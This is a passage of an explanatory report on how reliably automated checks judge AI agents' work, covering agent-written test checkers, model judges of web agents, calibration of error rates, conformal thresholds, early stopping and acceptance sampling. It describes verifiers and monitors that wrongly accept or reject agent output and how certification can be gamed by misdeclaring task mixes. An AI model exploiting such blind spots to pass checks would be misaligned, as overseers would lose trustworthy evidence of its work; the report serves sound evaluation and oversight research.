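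One of GPT-6 Astra's useless checkers was for a bank task in which a customer wants to close a credit card. The agent gave its checker a list of permitted tools but left out one that the bank's rules allow and that only looks up past disputes. All nine correct attempts used that tool, so the checker rejected them all. The agent's own trial solution did not use the tool, and the agent never saw a correct solution pass.

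Running a checker on one solution known to be correct would show if it rejects everything. This is easy if a correct solution already exists, but otherwise someone has to produce one. The test would not reveal a checker that accepts the expected solution but rejects other valid ones. Yin and colleagues suggest varying details of the solution that the task leaves open, such as which file contains the fix, but they did not test how well this works.

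The results also depend on the harness. Claude Opus 4.8's checkers accepted 67.7 per cent of correct attempts in the study's common harness and 75.8 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 56.8 to 32.3 per cent when the researchers used OpenAI's Codex. A company that changes its harness can't assume that published error rates still apply.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in tests that agents write for bug fixes. The best configuration wrote tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix for 59.29 per cent of tasks. The tests also accepted other correct patches and rejected incorrect ones for only 9.21 per cent of tasks.

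### Models that judge work on the web

When an agent books a table or compares prices on a website, there may be no program to test, so developers often ask a model to judge the agent's screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three such judges on 140 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. WebVoyager's judge reads a long series of screenshots and the agent's final answer, which can mislead it. WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and adds a record of the agent's actions. The researchers' own Universal Verifier first writes criteria for success and then looks for screenshots relevant to each one.

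| Judge | Model | Correct runs accepted | Wrong runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 76% | 45% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 56% | 10% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 67% | 22% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 43% | 7% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 1% |

When the original WebVoyager judge accepts a run, the odds that the run is correct increase by a factor of only 1.7. For the Universal Verifier the factor is about 68, but this estimate is very uncertain because the sample contained only about 59 wrong runs. On a second set of 106 runs, the verifier accepted 69 per cent of correct runs and 8 per cent of wrong ones, which gives a factor of about 9.

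Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 made WebVoyager's judge stricter with all runs. On the 140 runs, it made about 21 fewer false acceptances and about 16 more false rejections. The newer model is an improvement only if a false acceptance does more than about 0.8 times as much harm as a false rejection. GPT-4o and o4-mini are old models, so their rows are weak evidence about current judges, but a team that updates its judge should still measure both kinds of error again.

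The human labels were uncertain here too. Two people judged each run in the second set, and they agreed about 80 per cent of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. They could then change their labels after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict. The verifier appeared to reject 62 per cent of successful runs under the original labels and 35 per cent under the revised ones, although its verdicts were the same.

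Of the 34 judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some were clearly corrections. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, and an annotator had overlooked a cheaper car in the search results. But people who have read a check's reasoning can no longer judge that check independently. Rosset and colleagues used the later labels to compare the three judges on the second set, which may favour their own verifier. The verifier's low rate of false acceptance is better supported, because it hardly changed between the two rounds.

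### Why running the check again rarely helps

JCGM's vocabulary calls a measurement error systematic if it stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. Most of the errors described above are systematic. The pylint test rejects a differently named function on every run, and the Django test never uses a password that isn't text.

Suppose a test suite accepts 10 per cent of wrong patches. If its errors were random, a team could reduce the rate to 1 per cent by requiring two passes. If the errors instead come from one task in ten whose tests miss the fault, wrong patches on that task will pass every time, and the rate will still be 10 per cent after a hundred runs.

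Yin and colleagues' screening of existing benchmarks suggests that random checker errors can be rare. They excluded 45 of 267 tasks because the original checkers were faulty, but only one of those checkers gave different verdicts when rerun on the same case. In 35 of the others, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

The randomness in a model judge's verdicts can be small compared with its errors. Over three rounds of judging, the original WebVoyager judge accepted an average of 45 per cent of failed attempts, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If it had decided each of the roughly 59 failed attempts independently at random, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points. The judge must have made mostly the same mistakes each time, so a majority vote over repeated rounds would have corrected few of them.

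One flaw in a test can also affect patches from many agents. The 25 faulty Django patches were all wrongly accepted because of the same gap in the tests. The 2,184 patches that Yu and colleagues rejected came from at most about 250 tasks. A team estimating how often its tests are wrong therefore learns more from checking one patch on each of 100 tasks than from checking 100 patches on the same task. An average error rate is also a poor guide to any particular task. Passing the tests on the Django task is almost no evidence that a patch converts the password correctly, however reliable the suite is elsewhere.

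JCGM 106 assumes that engineers have already corrected for known systematic errors, but a yes-or-no verdict contains no number to adjust. The nearest equivalent is to repair the task's test, for example by adding a case where the password isn't text. Known average error rates can correct the pass rate of a whole batch, but they don't show which verdicts are wrong.

Metrologists discourage leaving a known error uncorrected and simply trusting the instrument less. *Additive or multiplicative corrections*, a worked example about pressure measurement, calls this a poor but common practice and warns that it can significantly affect conformity decisions. A team makes the same mistake if it knows about the pylint test but only trusts its whole suite a little less. It will keep rejecting correct patches for that task and will doubt sound verdicts on others.

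Unknown systematic errors are harder to detect because repeated runs produce the same error. Finding them requires a check that misses different errors. GPT-6 Astra's trial solutions for its own checkers often failed to provide one because they relied on the same mistaken assumptions as the checkers. Repeating a test once or twice still takes little effort and can show whether it is flaky. If the verdict does not change, the team will probably learn more from a reviewer who works from the original request and has not seen the tests.

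## Measuring a check's errors and setting its threshold

Published error rates vary so much with the task and the harness that a team has to measure those of its own check. Just as metrologists calibrate an instrument against a more trusted standard, the team compares the check's verdicts with reference judgements on a set of finished items. The share of correct items that the check accepts gives *s*, and the share of wrong items that it accepts gives *f*.

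*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes a calibration of this kind. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of points from different reviewers of a scientific paper and decide whether the points in each pair were similar. On 164 pairs with reference labels, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs, so *s* was 0.87. It wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, so *f* was 0.03.

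The two kinds of error should be counted separately because they can cancel out in the overall rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. It made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, yet the overall rate it produced was off by only 4 percentage points. The labelling form also showed the judge's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge biases the labels towards that verdict. A reviewer should give the reference judgement before seeing the check's verdict.

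### What the labels cost

Suppose a check rejects every one of *n* items that are known to be wrong. If its true false-acceptance rate is *f*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − f) to the power *n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on *f* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 items the bound is 4.9 per cent, so a check that rejected all 60 wrong items may still accept almost one wrong item in twenty. A single false acceptance among the 60 raises the bound to 7.7 per cent. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, the team needs 299 wrong items and no false acceptances.

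Wrong items become harder to find as agents improve. If an agent is right 90 per cent of the time, the team has to review about 600 of its tasks to find 60 wrong ones. Planting faults takes less work, but planted faults may be easier or harder for the check to catch than the agent's own.

### Uncertainty without a scale

Metrologists call a property such as "correct or wrong" a nominal property, meaning that it has categories but no magnitude. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) explain in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that such a property has no standard uncertainty, because a standard uncertainty is a standard deviation, which describes typical distances from a mean. Blood groups, for example, have a most common category but no mean, and there is no distance between group A and group O.

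The third edition of JCGM's vocabulary uses "measurement" only for quantities and "examination" for nominal properties. Not all metrologists want two words, and some publications from the US standards institute NIST use "measurement" for both. Bilson and colleagues reported that JCGM was discussing a chapter on nominal properties for the next edition, but that metrologists had not agreed how to express uncertainty about them.

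Their own proposal is to give a probability for each category and, where a single figure is useful, to summarise those probabilities. One candidate is information entropy, which for two categories with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q* is

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Entropy is one measure of how uncertain a classification is. With two categories, it is 0 when one is certain and 1 when both are equally likely. Another measure is Wilcox's variation ratio, which for two categories is twice the probability of the less likely one. A patch with a 90 per cent chance of being correct has an entropy of 0.47 and a variation ratio of 0.20.

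Entropy and the variation ratio are little help in deciding whether to accept a patch, because both are the same for a patch with a 10 per cent chance of being correct as for one with a 90 per cent chance. The decision requires the conformance probability, which for a yes-or-no check is calculated from *s*, *f* and the base rate.

### Correcting the success rate

Calibration also lets a team correct the agent's pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. Passes come from correct work that the check accepts and from wrong work that it accepts, so with a base rate of *p*,

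pass rate = ps + (1 − p)f = f + p(s − f)

Solving for *p* gives the formula already used to find the base rate from the pass rate, (pass rate − f) / (s − f). Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and it is now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose the hypothetical check, with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10, accepts 70 per cent of an agent's work. The corrected success rate is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 70.6 per cent.

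The correction is small here because the errors nearly cancel. Of 1,000 items, about 706 are correct and 294 are wrong. The check rejects 35 of the correct items and accepts 29 of the wrong ones. The correction is larger at other pass rates. A measured pass rate of 30 per cent becomes 23.5 per cent after correction, and one of 90 per cent becomes 94.1 per cent.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected figure. For *n* checked items, and calibration on *m₀* wrong and *m₁* correct ones, it is approximately

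[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where *a* is the pass rate. The first term in the brackets comes from the finite number of checked items, and the other two come from not knowing *f* and *s* exactly. The denominator makes the result unstable when *s* is close to *f*, because the check then accepts correct and wrong work almost equally often. The table applies the formula to an agent with a true success rate of 70.6 per cent, 1,000 checked items and 100 labels of each kind.

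| *s* | *f* | *s* − *f* | 95% margin on the corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | ±5 points |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | ±17 points |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | ±80 points |

A team could instead use its 200 labels on a random sample of the agent's work and count the correct items, which gives a margin of about ±6 points. The good check in the first row barely improves on that margin, and the other two checks give much wider ones. Lee and colleagues found similar results with real AI judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat a direct count with the same number of human labels. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

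With few labels, the formula can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels of one kind for its film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the pass rate is 100 per cent, the formula gives a success rate of at least 100 per cent for any *s* and *f*, so no correction could have revealed those defects.

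Even a precise correction does not show which 29 of the 700 accepted items are wrong.

### A threshold for a score without units

Some checks return a score, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 1. Researchers can adjust the scores to work as probabilities, so that, for instance, 80 per cent of the work rated 0.8 is correct. Even then, the score at which a team starts rejecting work is not a bound on the share of successful runs it wrongly rejects. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example, scaled here to 100,000 runs. The judge rates 99,000 of them 0.005, and 495 of these succeed. It rates the other 1,000 at 0.5, and 500 of these succeed. Both ratings are accurate as probabilities. A team might reject everything rated 0.01 or less, expecting to lose at most 1 per cent of its successful runs, but it would lose 495 of 995, or about half.

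Conformal methods set the threshold by ranking labelled cases. Suppose a team wants its judge to accept at most 5 per cent of wrong patches, and has 99 patches that it knows are wrong and did not use to develop the judge.

1. Run the judge on all 99 and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Set the threshold at the fifth-highest score.
3. Accept a new patch only if its score is above the threshold.

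If a new wrong patch comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. The judge accepts it only if it is in the top five, which has a probability of at most 5 in 100. In general, for a target rate α, the threshold must satisfy

(wrong calibration items above the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator accounts for the new patch. With fewer than 19 wrong items, the only way to meet a 5 per cent target is to accept nothing. Conformal risk control extends this rule from counts of errors to any loss that has a known maximum and never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, such as a capped repair cost.

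The 5 per cent is an average over the calibration sets the team could have drawn. With 99 wrong patches, about one set in twenty gives a threshold whose true false-acceptance rate is above 9 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that its threshold meets the target, the team has to use the second-highest score among those patches. With only 60 wrong patches, it has to use the highest score, which gives the same 4.9 per cent bound as a clean record on 60 items.

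This threshold makes acceptance stricter to allow for error, as a guard band does, but it doesn't need a tolerance limit or a normal curve. It also differs from a guard band in limiting only the average risk over all wrong work, not the risk at a particular score, so a patch that scores just above the threshold may be much riskier than one that scores 0.99.

The threshold also does not limit the share of accepted work that is wrong, because that share depends on the base rate too. A team could instead calibrate on a random sample of all its tasks and count those that are both wrong and above the threshold. That would bound the global consumer's risk, but only while the base rate stayed the same.

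### Stopping a failing run early

An agent's run may take dozens of steps, and a verifier that scores each step could stop a failing run before it uses more computing power. But each check is another chance to stop a good run by mistake. If each check had an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping a good run, ten checks would stop about 40 per cent of good runs.

E-valuator, the method that Sadhuka and colleagues developed, bounds the probability of stopping a successful run at any point. At each step *t* it calculates the ratio

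Mₜ = probability of the scores so far if the run will fail / probability of the same scores if it will succeed

A high ratio is evidence of failure. If both probabilities were known exactly, Ville's inequality would guarantee that at most 5 per cent of successful runs ever reach a ratio of 20, however long they last. But the researchers had to estimate the ratio from labelled runs, and a threshold based on a variant of this inequality stopped too many successful runs on several datasets.

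E-valuator therefore sets its threshold from data too. It uses one part of the calibration set to estimate the ratio, then records the highest ratio reached in each successful run in the other part. It picks one of these maxima as the threshold, high enough to ensure, with a chosen confidence, that no more than the target share of successful runs will ever exceed it. Because each maximum is taken over a whole run, the bound covers all the run's steps. With the researchers' settings, a target of 5 per cent requires at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold, in addition to the runs used to estimate the ratio.

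Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent, which is far looser than most teams would want. E-valuator stopped 78 per cent of failing runs and 31 per cent of successful ones. Treating the verifier's raw score as a probability stopped 84 per cent of failing runs, but also 60 per cent of successful ones.

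E-valuator bounds the rate of false rejections, which protects the producer. A run that it never stops may still be wrong, so someone has to check the result before accepting it. Sadhuka and colleagues note that users could swap the two hypotheses to bound missed failures instead. Either bound is an average over runs and assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

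### Learning the thresholds during use

A team can also keep calibrating as work arrives. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) describes an algorithm that uses two thresholds on an inexpensive verifier's score. It accepts work above the upper threshold, rejects work below the lower, and sends the rest to a slower, stronger verifier, such as a human expert. This middle range resembles the zone where a second check costs less than guessing, but error targets determine its limits instead of costs.

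Suppose the target for false acceptance is 5 per cent. Each time the strong verifier finds a wrong item, the algorithm adjusts the upper threshold. It raises the threshold by 0.95 of a step if the item scored above it, and lowers it by 0.05 of a step if the item scored below. These movements balance when 5 per cent of wrong items score above the threshold. The algorithm adjusts the lower threshold by the same logic, using correct items.

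The algorithm also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the strong verifier, because otherwise it could not detect errors in work it had accepted. If it checks one accepted item in ten, each check counts ten times in the adjustment.

On small Sudoku puzzles, strong verification of every step solved 44.2 per cent of puzzles and used 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The two-threshold method solved 43.1 per cent with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, and the weaker verifier alone solved 33.6 per cent. The reduction in strong checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, because the weaker verifier's scores separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly.

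The method bounds both the share of wrong work that it accepts without a strong check and the share of correct work that it rejects without one. It assumes nothing about the tasks, which may change over time. But each bound includes an allowance above the target, which shrinks slowly as items accumulate. With a step size of 0.05 and random checks on one clear case in ten (both figures invented), Kiyani and colleagues' formula turns a 5 per cent target into a 95 per cent confidence bound of 58 per cent after 500 wrong items. The bound falls to 15 per cent after 10,000 wrong items, which few teams will see from one agent, and to 8 per cent after 100,000.

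Hajihashemi and Shen's *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (October 2026) extended the method to a pool of verifiers. Its algorithm, OMVV, learns which verifier to use for each response, sets a separate pair of thresholds for each verifier, and requests a ground-truth verdict when the chosen verifier's result is inconclusive. It also takes into account how many of the model's other answers to the same question agree with the one under review.

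With both error targets set at 20 per cent, OMVV accepted between 14 and 20 per cent of wrong responses on four datasets and used ground-truth verdicts for 15 to 25 per cent of responses. The earlier method with a single verifier missed the false-acceptance target on all four, accepting between 26 and 84 per cent of wrong responses. In Kiyani and colleagues' own tests, the errors had settled near their targets. The new tests used a few hundred problems per dataset and two small verifiers that often gave wrong answers high scores. OMVV's theorem contains a similar allowance, so it does not guarantee the success OMVV showed experimentally on such short streams.

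GPT-4o provided the "ground truth" for two of the datasets, so the errors measured there are disagreements with GPT-4o. Similarly, a software team that used a senior engineer as the strong verifier would control how often its check disagrees with the engineer.

Both online methods control averages over the whole stream. If one fifth of the wrong work is on database migrations, a method could accept a quarter of the wrong migrations and none of the other wrong work and still meet a 5 per cent target. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest thresholds that depend on the task. A team could run the algorithm separately for each kind of task, but each stream would then be shorter, so its allowance would be larger.

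### Certifying the agent's answers directly

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a method that uses no separate check. The method asks a system the same question several times, for example ten, groups the equivalent answers and takes the most common one. A person then marks that answer right or wrong for 50 to 100 questions. The reliability level is the number of right answers divided by one more than the number of questions, so 96 right answers out of 100 give 96/101, or 95.0 per cent. The level was 94.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 on school mathematics and 66.5 per cent for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

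The level estimates how often the most common answer is right over all questions of that kind, if new questions resemble the ones that the person marked. On average it is slightly below the true rate, but a lucky sample can put it above. If 96 out of 100 answers are right, the ordinary 95 per cent lower bound on the true rate is only about 91 per cent. A system that gives the same wrong answer ten times looks certain on that question, and the person finds the mistake only if the question is in the sample.

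Mouzouni tested the method on single questions, where equivalent answers are easy to group. Ten correct patches for the same bug may all be written differently, so a team would need a reliable way to tell which ones do the same thing, and that check would have its own errors.

### New agents and new tasks

All these procedures except the online methods assume that new work resembles the calibration set. However, Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the agent's success rate changes, provided *s* and *f* stay the same. A conformal threshold set on wrong patches also remains valid after such a change. Neither method remains valid if a new agent makes mistakes that the check is less likely to catch.

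*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the comparison between them less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of an AI judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's, with *s* − *f* at 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma.

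Calibrating separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler also tried PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled success rate and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are uninformative. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

Fiedler recommends measuring *s* − *f* for each model before sharing a calibration between them. A clear difference is a reason not to share, but sharing may be unsafe even without one. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal and the judge's *s* − *f* did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

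A team that replaces its agent's model therefore needs fresh labels, and a small batch may not be enough to show whether the check still works. If the check accepted 3 of 60 wrong items from the old agent and accepts 9 of 60 from the new one, its false-acceptance rate may have tripled, but the difference could also be due to chance. The online methods collect fresh labels automatically, but they adjust only after the new agent's mistakes start to appear in the strong verifier's sample.

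## Accepting many tasks from a sample

Reviewing a batch of 500 patches from an agent takes a buyer about 167 hours at 20 minutes each. If no automated check is good enough to replace the reviewer, the buyer can review a random sample and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result, as factories have done for about a century.

Dodge and Romig described the method in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), published in the Bell telephone system's technical journal. An inspector examines *n* items drawn at random from the batch, which manufacturers call a lot. If at most *c* of them are bad, the inspector accepts the batch. Otherwise, the inspector examines the rest. Dodge and Romig call *c* the acceptance number.

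### Reading both risks off a curve

If a share *d* of a large batch is bad, then

chance of acceptance = Σ C(n, k) dᵏ (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. When *c* is 0, this reduces to (1 − d)ⁿ. Suppose the buyer reviews 59 patches and accepts the batch only if all of them are good. A batch with 5 per cent bad work passes with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. But a batch with only 1 per cent bad work passes 55 per cent of the time, so it fails 45 per cent of the time.

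A plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of acceptance against the share of bad work. The table shows points from the curves of two plans.

| Bad work in the batch | Accepted if 0 of 59 are bad | Accepted if at most 4 of 181 are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines both risks in terms of this curve. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch with a share of bad work that the consumer finds unacceptable. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch that is good enough. If 5 per cent bad work is unacceptable and 1 per cent is good enough, both plans have a consumer's risk of about 5 per cent, but the plan with three times the sample has a producer's risk of 4 per cent instead of 45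 per cent.

The larger sample can also take less work overall, because a failed batch has to be reviewed in full. Suppose 5 of the 500 patches are bad. The plan with 59 patches starts with about 20 hours of review, but the batch fails 47 per cent of the time and then needs another 147 hours, so the average is about 88 hours. The plan with 181 patches takes 60 hours and almost never leads to a full review.

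Dodge and Romig chose their plans by this kind of calculation. In their example, lots of 1,000 pieces usually contain 1 per cent defective pieces, and the consumer accepts a 10 per cent risk of passing a lot that is 5 per cent defective. The plan that needs the least inspection takes a sample of 130 pieces and allows 3 defects, with an average of 164 pieces inspected per lot. If the defect rate rose to 5 per cent, nine lots in ten would fail and the average would rise to about 913. The producer pays for those inspections, so it has a reason to fix the fault. If a buyer pays to review an agent's work, the supplier has no such incentive unless the contract passes the cost on to the supplier.

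Full review of failed batches also limits the average share of bad work that gets through. With the 59-patch plan and batches of 500, on average at most about 0.55 per cent of patches are bad after inspection. This is true however poor the agent becomes, because an agent that makes many mistakes has nearly all its batches reviewed in full. The limit holds only if the reviewers find and repair every bad patch they examine.

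### Reviewers who make mistakes

The curves assume that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer misses a fifth of bad work, a batch with 5 per cent bad work appears to have 4 per cent, and it passes with probability 0.96⁵⁹, or about 9 per cent, instead of 4.8 per cent. The buyer would have to review 74 patches instead of 59 to bring that risk back below 5 per cent.

Wrong rejections do even more damage to a plan that allows no failures. The hypothetical check from earlier sections accepts 95 per cent of correct work, so a batch with no bad work would pass a 59-item sample only 4.8 per cent of the time. METR's maintainers, who turned down about a third of the human patches their projects had already merged, would fail practically every batch. The buyer therefore needs a reference judgement on the sampled items, or at least a careful second look at those the check rejects. A second look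 takes little time, because the check would wrongly reject only about three of 59 correct patches.

### A batch treated as one measured item

JCGM 106 covers single items, but Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) extend it to lots and to the processes that produce them. The property they measure is the share of bad items, and the measurement uncertainty comes from sampling error. Their scheme applies to an agent's work as follows:

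| | One search page | A batch of patches |
|---|---|---|
| True value | Mean response time | Share of the batch that is bad |
| Measurement | Benchmark reading | Number of bad patches in the sample |
| Source of uncertainty | Errors in the benchmark | Which patches happened to be in the sample |
| Tolerance limit | 200 ms | 5% bad |
| Acceptance limit | 190 ms | 0 bad out of 59 |

A guard band can be used for a batch of patches, though not for a single patch, because the share of bad patches is a number. The 59-patch plan has a tolerance limit of 5 per cent and an acceptance limit of zero, so its guard band is 5 percentage points. Allowing 4 bad patches in a sample of 181 raises the acceptance limit to 2.2 per cent and narrows the guard band to 2.8 points.

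The extension also gives a conformance probability for the process after the sample has been inspected. Göb and colleagues represent prior knowledge of the share of bad items with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If the buyer assumes beforehand that every share is equally likely, and all *n* sampled items are good, the chance that the share exceeds a limit *x* is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. For 59 good patches and a limit of 5 per cent, that is 4.6 per cent. A buyer with records of earlier batches can use them instead of that assumption.

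Göb and colleagues applied their formulas to ISO 2859-1, the most widely used sampling standard in industry, and found that its plans leave the buyer with a high risk. For a lot of 1,200 items and a limit of 1 per cent bad, one plan accepts up to 2 bad items in a sample of 80, which is 2.5 per cent. Without prior knowledge, a process that gives this result has about a 95 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. Even with the best past record they consider, averaging 0.3 per cent bad, the chance is about 60 per cent. A buyer who copies a plan from the standard should check whether it protects the buyer or the supplier.

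A clean sample is also weak evidence that a batch contains no bad items. *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive* (Bernburg and Klauenberg, 2025) examines tests that use up the sampled items, so that only the rest of the lot matters. One plan in ISO 2859-2, the standard for isolated lots, requires inspecting 50 items out of 90. If all 50 are good, and every number of bad items was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one bad item among the other 40 is still 44 per cent. Under the same assumption, the chance that a whole batch of *N* is good after *n* good results is (n + 1)/(N + 1). If 59 patches sampled from a batch of 500 are all good, the chance that the whole batch is good is only 12 per cent.

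### Long documents and a fixed number of checks

If the buyer can tolerate a small share of bad items, a larger batch hardly needs a larger sample. A sample of 59 patches is enough for a batch of 1,000 or 100,000. But if a single false claim can make a report unfit to use, the sample of claims does need to grow with the report's length.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, analyse this case. A reviewer checks *b* of a document's *n* claims at random and passes the document if all of them are true. If *f* of the claims are false, the chance that it passes anyway is

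q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

If a share *p* of documents have no false claims, the probability that a passing document has none is p / (p + (1 − p)q). The table applies these formulas with *p* = 0.5, two false claims in each bad document and five checks.

| Claims in the document | Bad documents that pass | Passing documents with no false claims | Checks needed to raise the previous figure to 80% |
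|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |

With 80 claims, a pass raises the reviewer's confidence from 50 to only 53 per cent. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the pattern on documents they assembled from the labelled claims of a fact-checking benchmark. They used the labels as a perfect check, so the results were almost certain to match the formula. The test does not show how false claims are distributed in reports that AI systems write.

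When a fifth of all claims were false instead, regardless of the document's length, the value of a pass fell only from 82 to 76 per cent. The reviewer's problem is therefore worst when errors are few, as they may be in a good agent's work.

Bańka and Chudziak also assume that a long document is as likely as a short one to be free of false claims, which seems too optimistic. Suppose each claim independently has a 5 per cent chance of being false. If the buyer checks five claims and finds them all true, a document with 10 claims has a 77 per cent chance of being entirely true, because only five claims remain unchecked. With 80 claims, the chance is 2 per cent. The buyer can ask for shorter reports, check more claims, or decide in advance how many false ones to tolerate.

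### A failure rate with an expiry

A buyer may also have to decide whether to keep using an agent for future work. NIST distinguishes this kind of decision, about whether a process is acceptable, from decisions about what to do with a finished product. deVadoss proposes a conformance claim for AI systems that covers the process. The supplier claims that one frozen configuration, including the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits, fails on less than a stated share of tasks from a declared mix. The claim holds until the configuration has handled a stated number of tasks. If any part of the configuration changes, or monitoring raises an alarm, the claim lapses and a fallback takes over.

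For a limit of 5 per cent, the test uses 400 tasks and allows at most 11 failures. By the binomial formula, an agent has a 1.9 per cent chance of passing if its failure rate is exactly 5 per cent, a 46 per cent chance if it is 3 per cent, and an 89 per cent chance if it is 2 per cent. The supplier therefore needs an agent with a failure rate well below the limit to be confident of certification.

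All of deVadoss's data are synthetic, and the simulations leave out grading errors, which would greatly change how often agents pass. If the grader missed a fifth of failures, the agent that fails 5 per cent of the time would pass 12 per cent of the time instead of 1.9 per cent. If the grader rejected 2 per cent of correct work, the agent that fails 2 per cent of the time would pass about 13 per cent of the time instead of 89 per cent.

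A supplier can also pass by declaring an easier mix of tasks than the buyer will use. Suppose an agent fails on 2 per cent of routine tasks and 10 per cent of difficult ones, and the buyer will give it equal numbers of each. Its true failure rate is 6 per cent, so it would pass a test using the buyer's mix about 0.2 per cent of the time. If the supplier declares only routine tasks, the chance rises to 89 per cent.

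deVadoss simulated 500 deployments with eight kinds of task, in which the supplier could exaggerate the share of easy ones. In 421 of them the true failure rate was above 5 per cent. Certification of these agents rose from 0.2 per cent under honest declarations to 45.7 per cent when the supplier chose the most profitable declaration.

The proposed remedy is a fine based on the tasks that the agent later receives. On average, the fine exceeds that for an honest declaration by

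λ × (sum of the squared differences between declared and true shares)

In the example with two kinds of task, that sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the supplier no longer gains by declaring only routine tasks when λ is above about 1.8 times the value of certification. The supplier might still gain from a smaller exaggeration. In the simulation, false certifications fell to 1.2 per cent when λ was five times the value of certification, and to 0.2 per cent when it was ten times. This works only if someone other than the supplier sees the real tasks. The mix of tasks can also change without dishonesty, for example because users start giving harder tasks to an agent they have come to trust.

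Even a representative mix of tasks can hide a small group on which the agent does badly. In another of deVadoss's calculations, an agent fails on 15 per cent of the tasks in a group that makes up 1 per cent of its work, and on 2 per cent of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 2.13 per cent, and it passes the 400-task test 85 per cent of the time. With 1,600 tasks it passes almost every time, because a larger sample measures the overall failure rate more precisely and that rate is acceptable.

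deVadoss concludes that the 400-task test provides no evidence about the group. That is slightly too strong, but the test would include only about four of its tasks, and an agent that fails on 15 per cent of them would get all four right about half the time. A useful test needs 312 tasks from the group itself, or 31,200 in a sample from all the agent's work. A buyer who can recognise these tasks can select them directly and review only 312, but the agent must handle about 31,200 tasks before that many turn up. If the group consists of database migrations, the buyer will probably do better to review every one.

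### Certifying the agent again and again

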